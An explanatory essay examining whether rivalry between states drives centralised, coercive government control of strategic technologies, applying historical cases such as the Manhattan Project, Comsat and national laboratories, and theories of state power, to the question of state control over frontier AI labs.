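# State control of strategic AI programmes under international rivalry

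## The claim that rivalry brings state control of technology

When states compete over a technology they think bears on their survival, someone has to decide whether a government department, a private firm, or the two together under contract will develop it. In 1942 the United States gave its atomic bomb project to the Army. According to the Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED*, the Army created the Manhattan Engineer District that August and in September put Colonel Leslie Groves, an engineer whose earlier work included the Pentagon, in charge of the whole effort. Within two days Groves moved to obtain a production site in Tennessee that his predecessor had put off acquiring until it could be studied further.

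Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by a Stanford University institute, lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies made 87 alone and five with universities, while universities alone made one. OpenAI made the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba with 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count, but companies' share is so large that a few omissions would hardly change it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, contrasts the private lead in AI with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where governments played a much larger role.

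One explanation for the difference is rivalry. In 1942 the United States was at war and feared that Germany would build the bomb first. On this view, AI companies have kept their independence because the rivalry with China is still mild by comparison, and they will lose that independence if the rivalry intensifies. The general claim, called the *rivalry hypothesis*, is that centralised, coercive state control of a technology grows with external rivalry and declines when the rivalry eases.

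Another explanation is that the technologies differ. Nobody could sell atomic bombs to the public, whereas AI models have paying customers. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Two cases cannot establish which explanation is right, because the severity of the rivalry and the kind of technology both changed between them.

### Strategic technology, rivalry and programme

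A *strategic technology* is a technology that a government believes could decide its security or standing against a rival state. Belief is the test because governments act on what they believe, and they are sometimes wrong. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, take up the neighbouring question of which technologies officials ought to treat as strategic. They answer with a rough formula:

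Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality covers the benefits and harms that fall outside the firm or military service making the decision, which therefore invests too little or neglects a risk. Nationalization, in this formula, measures how far those outside effects help one nation at another's expense, not whether the state owns the asset. Basic medical research scores low on nationalization because its findings soon reach rivals too. Because the factors are multiplied, even a very important asset can have a low overall score. Ding and Dafoe note that this may be true of nuclear weapons if states already take full account of everything at stake in them.

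Their main historical case shows how a government can be wrong about what it needs to control. In 1986 the US government, worried about its defence base, treated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated five-year limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Ding and Dafoe consider this a mistake because many of the tools were standard products that no single country dominated, and because the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain whose growth was reducing American dependence on Japan.

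Japan was also an ally. Ding and Dafoe call the episode a technology rivalry, but *rivalry* in the rivalry hypothesis means security competition between states, not competition between firms for customers or between friendly countries for export markets. *Strategic Rivalries*, an article from the US Army War College, defines rivalry by three conditions: each state sees the relationship as more adversarial than cooperative, each is strong enough to challenge the other, and the relationship keeps producing threats or disputes that could turn military. The United States and China meet this definition, as do India and China. Thompson, Sakuwa and Hosur Suhas, in *Analyzing strategic rivalries in world politics*, define rivals more briefly as states that view one another as threatening competitors and treat each other as enemies.

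Scholars disagree about what counts as a rivalry. *Perceptions of Rivalry* lists open questions, including whether rivals must have clashed militarily and whether a country as much weaker than the United States as North Korea can be its rival. A writer in War on the Rocks, a national-security outlet, uses "rivalry" only for states that try to undermine each other's capacity to compete, and "competition" for anything milder. The three-condition definition suits this question best because it includes long rivalries without open war, which are needed to separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of war.

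These definitions sort pairs of states into rivals and non-rivals. Testing the rivalry hypothesis also requires a measure of intensity, because the hypothesis concerns rivalry that grows and eases. Military crises, arms spending and leaders' private statements about the other side's intentions give some indication of intensity. A government's treatment of its own technology firms cannot serve as an indicator, because the test would then assume the link it is supposed to establish.

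A *programme* is an organised effort, with its own people and money, to develop or produce a particular technology. Either a state agency or a company can run one. If only state-run efforts counted, every programme would be under state control by definition, and the hypothesis could never be proved false. A government may also control a programme without controlling the technology, because other firms or foreign laboratories are also developing it.

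### Four premises and what would count against them

The rivalry hypothesis packs together four premises:

1. Rivalry raises the perceived cost of coming second.
2. Governments respond by taking decisions away from firms and researchers.
3. They compel where bargaining fails.
4. They give the powers back when the rivalry eases.

A government's actions could support the first claim but not the second, or the first three but not the last, so each claim needs its own test.

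A company that loses a race to market usually loses revenue and can try again, but a state that loses a race for a weapon may not get another chance. Officials who believe this will spend more and take greater risks to be first. How far they go should depend on the technology. Ding and Dafoe describe assets with a "cumulative logic", where experience and scale carry the early leaders further ahead. They note that China's defence firms still trail the top makers of aircraft engines despite government support. Coming second is a serious disadvantage in such a field, but it should matter less where the gains come from spreading a technology through the whole economy, as with railways and electricity. Ding and Dafoe, writing before the present generation of AI models, thought that this infrastructural side mattered most in AI.

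It would be evidence against the first premise if officials faced a hostile and capable rival but their private papers showed them treating the technology as ordinary business. Officials may also be alarmed about something other than the rival. People in the current debate give many other reasons for control. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold, and he worries about jobs and freedom. Adam Thierer, who opposes government control, observes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that calls for central management follow every major technological revolution, and that the stated reasons include safety, job protection and wealth-sharing.

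The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists four events that could push Washington towards tighter control: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major development that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Only the last requires any change in what China does. Outside AI, the US government has usually taken stakes in private companies during wars or crises, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In one of those crises, the financial collapse of 2008, it shored up hundreds of banks and financial institutions although no foreign adversary was involved. If most episodes of state control had causes like these, danger or emergency in general would explain them better than rivalry does.

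Fear of losing does not by itself determine how a government responds. Officials can take over decisions about what to build, who may work on it and who may use the result. They can also leave those decisions to their own firms and spend more, place orders with several competing firms, or try to cut off the rival's supplies. A government that plainly feared coming second but took only measures of this latter kind would count against the second premise.

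A large customer can steer a firm without giving it orders, so government spending can make it hard to tell whether the state is in control. The test therefore has to compare who made particular decisions before and after. For AI, The Cairo Review suggests looking at custody of the systems, authority to release them, control of access, and the final say over their use. Public statements do little to settle who holds these powers. In November 2026 the US Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the attorney general as saying that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators". This indicates who will do the work, but not who will decide when a model is fit for release.

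Coercion means securing compliance by legal compulsion or a credible threat, as opposed to payment or persuasion. The third premise implies an order of events in which the government offers terms, the firm or researcher refuses, and the government then compels. A case without a refusal can't test the premise. For example, Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan District Formed* recounts that Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research office, recommended to President Roosevelt that an Army organisation take full responsibility for the bomb. A counterexample would be a case in which the rivalry was severe and the government had the legal means to compel, but it responded to a refusal by offering more money, finding another supplier or giving up. Compulsion before any offer would also count against the premise, which implies that governments compel only after a refusal.

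Agreements that a firm signs under threat of compulsion are harder to classify. The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president prioritise contracts, allocate materials and fund production for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government can use it to compel companies to accept contracts. A company that knows this may accept terms it would otherwise have rejected, and the contract will look voluntary on paper. Only evidence of what officials threatened, or of what the company's managers expected, can distinguish it from a contract the company signed freely.

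The rivalry hypothesis differs from the simpler idea that states accumulate control over time because it predicts that states give powers back when rivalry eases. Powers that stayed in force years after the rival had collapsed or made peace would count against it. Some scholars expect this and call it the ratchet effect, in which state power that expands in a crisis never shrinks all the way back. It would also count against the hypothesis if a government gave up powers while the rivalry was as intense as ever, because something other than easing must have led it to do so.

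It also matters who receives the powers. On 1 January 1947, sixteen months after the end of the Second World War, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army's Manhattan Engineer District, so control remained with the state. Relations with the Soviet Union were worsening by then, and a defender of the hypothesis could argue that a new rivalry had replaced the old one without any easing in between. That may well be right in this case, but a defender could say something similar in almost any case, and if that defence is always allowed, no evidence can count against the hypothesis. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding when a rivalry eased before they look at what happened to the controls.

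### The parts of an AI programme

A *frontier lab*, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, a very large set of numbers. The lab sets them in a *training run*, a long computation that repeatedly adjusts the weights as the model processes data. Stanford HAI reports that leading models train for more than 100 days on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), although several of the biggest developers no longer publish such figures.

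After a training run, the model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file can use the model without paying for the run, provided they have machines to operate it on. The weights are therefore an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, and governments have an obvious reason to want custody of them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model while the developer keeps the weights. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, after which no government can recall every copy.

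*Compute* is the processing capacity used to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all of the leading ones. The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government when they planned training runs above 10^26 operations. The requirement ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

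Because frontier training runs need so many chips, a state could control them through compute. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act's powers over materials and facilities might let a president monopolise compute for a government project. This would effectively ban private frontier runs without any transfer of ownership, though she adds that its feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

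Labs often rent remote access to computers in the data centres of a *cloud provider*, so the provider can learn things about a model that the government does not know. According to press reports discussed in The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business alerted US officials in 2026 to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the government directed a temporary restriction on access to it.

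### Why the question became live

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work. Early in 2026 the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models, and Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its cyber capabilities. In June an executive order created a voluntary process for labs to give the government early access to new models. That month President Trump told reporters that he was open to a partnership with the AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treats this remark as support for partial public ownership. CBS News reported that the federal government held stakes in 41 companies by December.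 Trump was reportedly considering a stake in the chip designer Nvidia, although he had said in November that legal problems worried him.

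## Ownership, centralisation and coercion are different things

The phrase "state control" covers at least three situations: the state owns the laboratory, a few officials make decisions that many firms used to make separately, or people comply because the law will punish them if they refuse. These are easy to confuse because they often occur together in wartime, but a government can have any of them without the others. For example, it can own shares in a company and never vote them, or it can forbid a company to publish its research even if it owns none of the shares.

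The rivalry hypothesis is about centralisation and coercion, not ownership, so the US government's stakes in 41 companies do not support it by themselves. They would support it if officials had responded to a rival by using the shares to take decisions away from managers.

### How to measure each dimension

*Ownership* is legal title to assets, which in AI include company shares, data centres and model weights. A government can own all of a company or only a tenth of it. Owners can also let someone else run their property, so title alone does not show who makes the decisions.

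*Centralisation* depends on how many bodies make the decisions. Suppose five labs each choose when to start a training run, and a new law then requires them all to get a licence from the same agency. That agency can now stop every run, even though the labs' owners have not changed. A private company could also centralise a technology by buying all its competitors.

*Coercion* depends on what happens to someone who refuses. An engineer who can turn down a government job and keep her old one is not coerced, but one who would go to prison for refusing is. A company that would lose its largest customer falls in between. Since payment does not count as coercion, losing an ordinary contract should not count either. But officials are coercing the company if they threaten to punish it in an unrelated part of its business, for example by blocking its exports.

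Governments rarely control everything about a technology, so it also matters which decisions they control. Five are especially important:

- research direction: what people work on
- secrecy: who may know the results
- inputs: who gets the money, materials, staff and compute
- release: when the product goes out, and to whom
- use: what its users may do with it

The Department of War and Anthropic argued about use in 2026, whereas the temporary restriction on Fable 5 concerned release. Neither was about what Anthropic should research. President Biden's 2023 reporting rule left all five decisions with the labs, but gave officials information they would need to take one over later.

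### Despotic and infrastructural power

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two kinds of state power. *Despotic power* is the range of actions a state's leaders can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Mann illustrates it with a queen who can have anyone beheaded on a whim, as long as the person is within reach. *Infrastructural power* is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. It depends on such things as literacy, standard weights and measures, and fast communication.

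Mann treats despotic and infrastructural power as independent, which gives four types of state. Medieval European kingdoms had little of either. The Roman emperors had great despotic power but limited means of reaching their subjects. Modern capitalist democracies are the reverse. They can tax wages at source and enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day, but voters, financiers and the law constrain their leaders. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came closest to having both kinds of power.

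A government that feels threatened by a rival could respond by building up either despotic or infrastructural power. Mann suggests that Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural power to gain despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. If he is right, a government that wants to win has a reason to bargain with its own firms and workers. But he makes the point in a parenthesis and gives no figures, so it still needs checking against wartime programmes.

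Mann also thinks that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no overall trend. The rivalry hypothesis predicts a rise and a fall, so it might be right about officials' freedom to act without negotiation but wrong about the agencies, staff and records they build up in the meantime.

Coercion overlaps with despotic power but is not the same thing. Taxes are compulsory, yet Mann lists the ability to collect them at source among the infrastructural powers. Similarly, an order to an AI company under the Defense Production Act would be coercive, but it would not be despotic in Mann's sense as long as officials kept to limits that Congress had negotiated and the company could challenge their actions in court.

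States can also act through firms they do not own. Stokols and Kollar (2024), in *Extended state infrastructure power in an age of networked competition*, adapt Mann's idea to such cases in a comparison of Thailand and Taiwan. One example is the Thai company CP Group, whose connections to China let it act as a go-between for the two countries and win state infrastructure contracts. Both the firm and the state gain from such an arrangement, so it is hard to say that either controls the other.

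### Soft nationalisation

In 2024 the AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke forecast how the US government would come to control American AI labs. They were responding to predictions of a new Manhattan Project, in which Washington would merge the labs into one state programme. They expected *soft nationalisation* instead, meaning growing state control over privately owned firms through many separate measures. They list thirteen sets of these measures, or policy levers, in four groups:

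- Management: inspections, permanent government liaisons inside labs, seats on the board, approval of executives, and joint projects.
- Operations: reporting rules, licences for large training runs, limits on customers and uses, and control over compute.
- Security: clearances for staff, limits on their travel, classification of research, cybersecurity rules, and a government off-switch for deployed models.
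- Finance: government shareholdings, caps on profits, and special taxes.

Most sets of measures range from mild to severe. With compute, the government might begin by requiring companies to report what chips they have. It could then cap how much compute any one project may use, require permits, allocate compute through a central body and finally take over the largest clusters. With shareholdings, it might start with a minority stake or a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions, then move to a majority stake or a full buyout.

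Cheng and Katzke expect officials to combine levers step by step because security concerns arise one at a time. Each time, the government looks for a package that is strong enough to address the concern and is legally and politically feasible. They illustrate this with three hypothetical scenarios, which they do not offer as predictions. When China and Saudi Arabia lure away top researchers, Washington restricts those researchers' movements, places liaisons in the labs and funds joint research. When intelligence agencies find that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous drones, Washington adds security clearances, board seats and permits for advanced chips. The government buys a company outright only in the last scenario, after a biotechnology start-up finds a way to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. It also bans private research on the method.

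In that last scenario, the government takes the most control because it does not want any private company to have such dangerous technology, and no foreign rival is involved. Cheng and Katzke expect competition with China to drive most of the growth in control, so their forecast generally agrees with the rivalry hypothesis. But their most extreme case fits the alternative explanation, that governments take control of whatever they find dangerous.

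They give three reasons for treating full nationalisation as a last resort. Policymakers would fear destroying the competition and variety that put American AI ahead. It would also be very hard, because companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars and have tied their AI labs closely to the rest of their business. Finally, lesser measures would probably be enough.

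Google's size makes a government purchase unlikely, but Washington could take over a lab or a set of model weights without buying the parent company. Cheng and Katzke accept that taking only the labs is more plausible, but argue that the labs are too entangled with their parents. That argument applies less well to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are companies in their own right. The case that a takeover is unlikely therefore depends mostly on whether lesser measures would be enough, and that will vary with what officials want. Inspections and permits might satisfy a government that wants to keep weights away from foreign spies, but would not satisfy one that wants to direct the research itself.

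The forecast is also hard to disprove because the term is so broad. One early reader objected that government contracts and some kinds of oversight are too mild to count, since most American industries are heavily regulated and nobody describes them as softly nationalised. The reply conceded that the term did not fit many of the individual levers. The list also includes majority ownership and full acquisition, which are nationalisation in the ordinary sense. If everything from a reporting rule to a buyout counts, almost any future would confirm the forecast. Events could contradict only the predicted order of measures. Cheng and Katzke would be wrong if Washington seized a frontier lab before it had seriously tried lesser measures.

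### Four hard cases

The table below scores four arrangements that are hard to classify as simply public or private. The scores are rough judgements. Those for centralisation and coercion apply only to the decisions in the last column, so a government can score "high" while controlling very little of the technology.

| Case | State ownership | Centralisation | Coercion | Decisions the state controls |
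|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned, contractor-operated plant | High | High | Low | Research direction, secrecy, use |
| Comsat under the 1962 act | None | Medium | Medium | Some inputs, terms of release |
| Secrecy order on a private inventor | None | High | High | Secrecy |
| Voluntary accord under threat of regulation | None | Low | Depends on the threat | Usually part of release |

The best-known example of a government-owned, contractor-operated plant is Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. According to *Historical perspective*, the federal government owned the site, buildings and equipment, while the University of California supplied the employees and managers. Many US national laboratories still work this way. The government sets the research objectives and controls security and safety, and the contractor runs daily operations, according to the DOE Office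 of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. The arrangement is attractive partly because contractors can avoid many federal restrictions on pay and hiring (Congressional Research Service, 2026), which helps them recruit scientists.

Ownership and centralisation both score high because the state holds the assets and one department sets the goals. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.6* (2026), which contains the US rules for these contracts, also requires officials to secure broad rights to step into technical and managerial decisions if necessary. Officials may hesitate to use these rights, since *Subpart 17.6* also states that the government is often limited in its ability to replace a contractor. The research organisation Battelle has held the contract for the Pacific Northwest laboratory since 1965, and the DOE Office of Science lists it as never having faced a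 competing bid.

Coercion is low because the contractor signs willingly and is paid, and its scientists can resign. The secrecy rules are coercive, however, because staff who reveal classified work can go to prison.

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to represent the United States in a global system of commercial communications satellites. *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, the part of the act that set up the company, specified that it would operate for profit and would "not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government". The president appointed three of the fifteen directors, with the Senate's consent. Telephone and telegraph companies that held shares elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*, communications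 companies such as AT&T owned half of the shares and members of the public owned the rest.

State ownership was therefore zero. Centralisation is scored as medium because one company took on the American role, but several bodies shared the decisions about it. Under the U.S. Congress's *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, the president supervised Comsat's dealings with foreign governments, and NASA launched its satellites for a fee. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone services, approved the satellites' technical characteristics, Comsat's borrowing and any share issues after the first. It also ensured that all authorised carriers could use the system on fair terms.

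Coercion scores medium because investors bought Comsat's shares freely, but the FCC's decisions were binding on the company. The FCC could order Comsat to add facilities and could make one carrier sell some of its Comsat shares to another at a fair price. Congress also reserved the right to change or repeal the act at any time. The sections on the board and financing remained in force until March 2000, according to GovInfo.

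Comsat fits poorly with the rivalry hypothesis. The president signed the Communications Satellite Act on 31 August 1962, in the middle of the space race and less than two months before the Cuban missile crisis, yet Congress gave commercial satellite communications to a company owned by private shareholders. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that commercial telephone and television links were not the part of space technology that most worried US officials. The act gives this reply some support, because it let the government build separate satellite systems for its own needs, so the state could keep control of military communications and leave the commercial side to Comsat.

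Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US defence agencies can have the patent office withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The inventor still owns the invention and can claim compensation, but risks up to two years in prison for deliberately disclosing it. Coercion is therefore high, although there is no state ownership. Centralisation is also high, because a few agencies make a decision that each inventor would otherwise make. These ratings apply only to secrecy, since the order does not tell the inventor what to work on next.

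Mann offers a reason why the most coercive of the four measures falls on the weakest party. He argues that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and small groups but weak against dominant ones. A very large company may therefore be able to negotiate an agreement where a lone inventor would receive an order. If he is right, differences in coercion between cases may reflect the target's strength, so a fair test of the rivalry hypothesis has to compare targets of similar strength.

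Suppose that officials tell AI companies to sign a voluntary accord promising certain safeguards or face a new law, and the companies sign. The state owns nothing, and each company still makes its own decisions within the terms of the accord, so centralisation is low. Coercion is harder to score, as it is for contracts that firms sign knowing the government could invoke the Defense Production Act. Legislatures can always pass new laws, so the accord counts as coerced only if officials made a specific threat that they could carry out.

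The June 2026 order on early access to new models is a borderline case of coercion. It rejected compulsory licensing in favour of a voluntary 30-day channel, but according to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe that officials expect labs to take part and to consult them about major launches. That expectation is not yet a threat, but the score would rise if a lab declined and then lost export permissions or government approvals elsewhere. The White House accord of September 2026 raises the same question of whether labs can decline without being penalised.

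### The same facts under two names

Writers often disagree about whether a government has nationalised something because they differ over whether ownership or authority should determine the label. The Cairo Review describes the United States as far from formal nationalisation of its AI labs, but says soft nationalisation is "already underway". Someone who reserves the word for a transfer of ownership would say no nationalisation of any kind has taken place, because the labs still belong to their shareholders. Someone else might call the same measures ordinary regulation. All three could agree about who owns the labs, what the June order requires and what happened to Fable 5.

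In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued the passenger railway Amtrak for refusing to display his political billboard. Congress had stated in Amtrak's founding law, as it had in Comsat's, that the company was not a government agency. The Court held that this disclaimer was valid for matters within Congress's power, such as whether Amtrak had to follow administrative procedure laws, but did not settle whether Amtrak had to respect free speech. For that purpose, the Court held that Amtrak was part of the government, because the government had created it by special law to serve public goals and had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

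An encyclopaedia entry on the case, *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp. 513 U.S. 374 (1995)*, concludes that the ruling also makes Comsat part of the government. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Court's test because the president appointed only three of Comsat's fifteen directors. The entry appears to give more weight to the company's creation by statute than to control of its board.

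Two writers who disagree about "nationalisation" can test whether their dispute is only about the word by asking instead who owns the assets, how many bodies make the decisions, what happens to those who refuse, and which decisions are at stake. If they give the same answers, they disagree only about the word. If one thinks a lab could safely refuse the government early access to its next model and the other does not, they disagree about a fact, and what happens to the first lab that refuses will be evidence about who is right.

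## Why rivalry might centralise control, and what might prevent it

The rivalry hypothesis needs an explanation of why a government that fears a rival would take over decisions instead of just spending more. Historians of the state have looked for one in the cost of war, political scientists in the behaviour of opposition parties, and organisation theorists in the way people handle information under threat. There is also a practical argument that one large project keeps secrets better and wastes less than several small ones.

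### War and the growth of the state

The German historian Otto Hintze argued in the early twentieth century that a state's constitution depends heavily on its military situation. Prussia, with open borders and hostile neighbours, developed a standing army and a powerful royal bureaucracy. England was protected by the sea and could leave much of its government to Parliament and the local gentry.

The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued that military rivalry centralised power because rulers needed resources for their armies. In Friedberg's summary of the argument, in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), changes in military technology forced early modern kingdoms to raise larger and more capable armies to survive. Rulers obtained the necessary money, recruits and supplies through taxes, conscription and requisitions. To do this reliably, they built tax systems and bureaucracies,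 which gave the centre more power over the rest of the country. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* describes the logic as partly a bargain, in which rulers and groups in society pool resources because they all want protection.

Tilly argues that a state needs more military power to survive, that it has to extract the means from its own population, and that extraction requires permanent central agencies. Extraction is the hardest part of this argument to apply to a strategic technology, because a government that already has an efficient tax system can pay a firm for what it wants. The argument therefore explains why the state has the money, but not why officials would take over the firm's laboratory. It could explain a takeover if firms held something that money could not buy in time, such as scarce materials in the middle of a war. It also gives no reason for the new agencies to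 shrink again, so it supports only the half of the rivalry hypothesis about growth.

### How a threat can strengthen leaders

Gibler (2010), in *Outside-In*, observed that few theories explain how an external threat leads to centralisation at home. In his own theory, a serious threat gives opposition groups strong incentives to support the leader, even in non-democracies. The leader then uses this support to reduce the number of *veto players*, the people or institutions that can block a policy change. For example, a president might persuade a frightened legislature to give up its right to approve arms contracts.

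Gibler tests whether challenges to a state's homeland territory affect its number of veto players. He chose these challenges because he expects them to matter most to ordinary people and politicians, and he reports evidence from domestic politics that territorial disputes differ fundamentally from other international conflicts. Gibler and Miller (2014), in *External territorial threat, state capacity, and civil war*, extended the argument with data on all states from 1946 to 2007. They argue that governments under territorial threat increase their military personnel, and that a public seeking security usually provides the resources willingly. Karreth, Tir and Gibler, in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, use territorial threat to explain why some democracies collapse. In their account, the threat concentrates authority in the executive and justifies a large army,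 and both weaken democratic institutions.

Gibler's theory gives the rivalry hypothesis only limited support. China does not claim any part of the United States, so Washington might not count as threatened in Gibler's sense, however intense the rivalry became. Beijing fits the theory better because it regards Taiwan as its own territory. The theory also predicts fewer veto players in government, which is different from state control of a technology. A leader could remove every veto player and still let private firms decide what to build. The theory implies that a threatened government would find it easier to take over decisions from firms, but not that it would want to.

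Other researchers dispute the claim that the opposition rallies to the leader. Galindo-Silva (2020), in *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity*, notes that many countries involved in external conflicts have seen factional politics, and often civil war, instead of unity. He models how external threats affect *fiscal capacity*, the state's ability to raise taxes. In one case, a higher risk of external conflict makes the government less likely to lose power but also makes a foreign invasion more likely. The government then builds this capacity only if the country's institutions are sufficiently "incohesive", which in this literature means that they do little to make those in power share the benefits with everyone else. A plausible reason is that politicians in such a country gain most from a strong tax system when they expect to stay in charge of it.

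External threats can both increase and restrain state coercion. *External threats, capacity, and repression* covers developing countries from 1980 to 2016 and finds that threats increased government repression directly, but also strengthened the state's capacity, and more capable states repressed less. In Mann's terms, a threat can raise both despotic and infrastructural power, and the added infrastructural power restrains some of the despotism. Repression here means violations such as torture and political imprisonment, so the result is only weak evidence of how governments treat companies.

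### What threat does inside organisations

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organisations respond to threats in similar ways. In their account, those under threat pay attention to fewer sources of information, and control passes to fewer people higher in the hierarchy. Both changes make familiar responses more likely. If governments behave like this, a threatened government is likely to transfer decisions from outsiders to a few senior officials.

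Staw and colleagues built the theory by reviewing earlier research, much of it done in the 1940s and 1950s on individuals under stress, and they acknowledged that the studies defined threat and control in different ways. They also predicted that cohesion would fall and control would loosen if members blamed the threat on failings within the group or did not expect to win. A government that blamed its own officials for falling behind a rival might therefore give more freedom to outsiders.

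Threat-rigidity theory covers any circumstance in which people expect harm to their vital interests, including those that involve no rival. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Changes in the work environment for creativity*, applied it to a company that was cutting staff. Evidence for threat rigidity would therefore support an explanation based on emergencies in general just as well as one based on rivalry.

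Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the centralisation idea on 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student believed he was working with a partner, either a higher-ranking lieutenant or a lower-ranking seaman. He chose which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw his partner's answer, and then gave a final answer. The patterns had no clear right answer, and the experimenters made the partner disagree most of the time. They told students in the stress conditions to expect tear gas in the room and said that the student's own score would count for the whole team.

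Students who outranked their partners listened to them more under stress, whereas they should have listened less if stress centralises authority. They kept their own answer in 73 per cent of disagreements without stress and 60 per cent under stress. For students with a higher-ranking partner, the figure fell from 57 to 41 per cent. This is good evidence against a universal reflex to centralise authority under stress, but leaders can take more advice and still make every decision themselves. A two-person task lasting minutes is also very different from the work of a ministry.

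't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin (1993), in *Crisis Decision Making*, examined the idea with case studies of real crises, including wars, riots, hostage-takings and disasters. They point out that "centralisation" has meant three things in this field: a few top officials decide, the national government takes over from local authorities, or the country accepts emergency rule under a strong leader. All three happen. But the cases also contained seven other patterns:

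- informal decentralisation
- planned decentralisation
- conflict between agencies
- failing or declining to decide
- paralysis
- improvisation by people on the spot
- passing responsibility to someone else

Rivalry can also lead a state to decentralise authority deliberately, and the reason to do so is stronger the more a rival could gain by attacking the centre. During the Cold War, American strategists feared that Soviet missiles might destroy the leadership in Washington before it could order a response. Presidents from Eisenhower onwards therefore authorised some military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack themselves if a strike had disabled the capital.

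't Hart and colleagues think the pattern depends mainly on how much time officials believe they have, whether they work at the top or in the field, and how the organisation operated before the crisis. Agencies tend to put their disputes aside when a decision is needed within hours, but the disputes grow when there is more time. *Models of crisis decision making and the 1990-91 Gulf War* partly supports this with evidence from a single war. It reports that presidents were most powerful in crises, while bureaucratic politics diminished and did more to explain the formulation of options and the postwar budgets.

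't Hart and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the alternatives, so the cases show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. Their hypotheses about time pressure had also not yet been tested. If those hypotheses are right, a technology programme that runs for years should be controlled differently from a missile crisis. Officials would have time to fight over who runs the programme, and a president's formal authority might conceal several agencies pursuing different aims. Later research has not settled when threat leads to tighter control. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2025), DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues reviewed more than four decades of work on threat rigidity and concluded that researchers had often departed from the theory's assumptions and still needed to establish which threats produce rigid responses.

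### One project or several

None of these theories explains why a single project would work better, but officials may believe it would. A government might merge competing teams for three reasons. Secrecy may be easier to enforce at one organisation than at several. The technology may need a plant or a computer too large for any one team to afford. Separate teams may also pay for the same experiments and repeat one another's mistakes.

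Whether merging is worthwhile depends on how much it improves the chance of success. The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose a government funds three teams, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, and their results are independent. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, or 65.7 per cent

A merged project with the combined budget needs a better than 65.7 per cent chance of success to beat the separate teams, so tripling one team's budget has to more than double its chance. That is hard if the main obstacle is a shortage of ideas, since extra staff may all pursue the same wrong idea, but much easier if the obstacle is scale. If a third of the money buys too small a plant and leaves each team with a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14.3 per cent. A merged project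 with a 30 per cent chance would be about twice as likely to succeed.

Changing the assumptions moves the target in both directions:

| Assumptions about the three teams | Chance a merged project must beat |
|---|---:|
| 30 per cent each, independent | 65.7% |
| 30 per cent each, with a shared obstacle that stops all three 40 per cent of the time | 52.5% |
| Sharing results raises each team to 40 per cent, still independent | 78.4% |
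| Sharing raises each to 40 per cent, with the same shared obstacle | 57.8% |
| 30 per cent each, independent, but any leak cancels a success | 53.2% |

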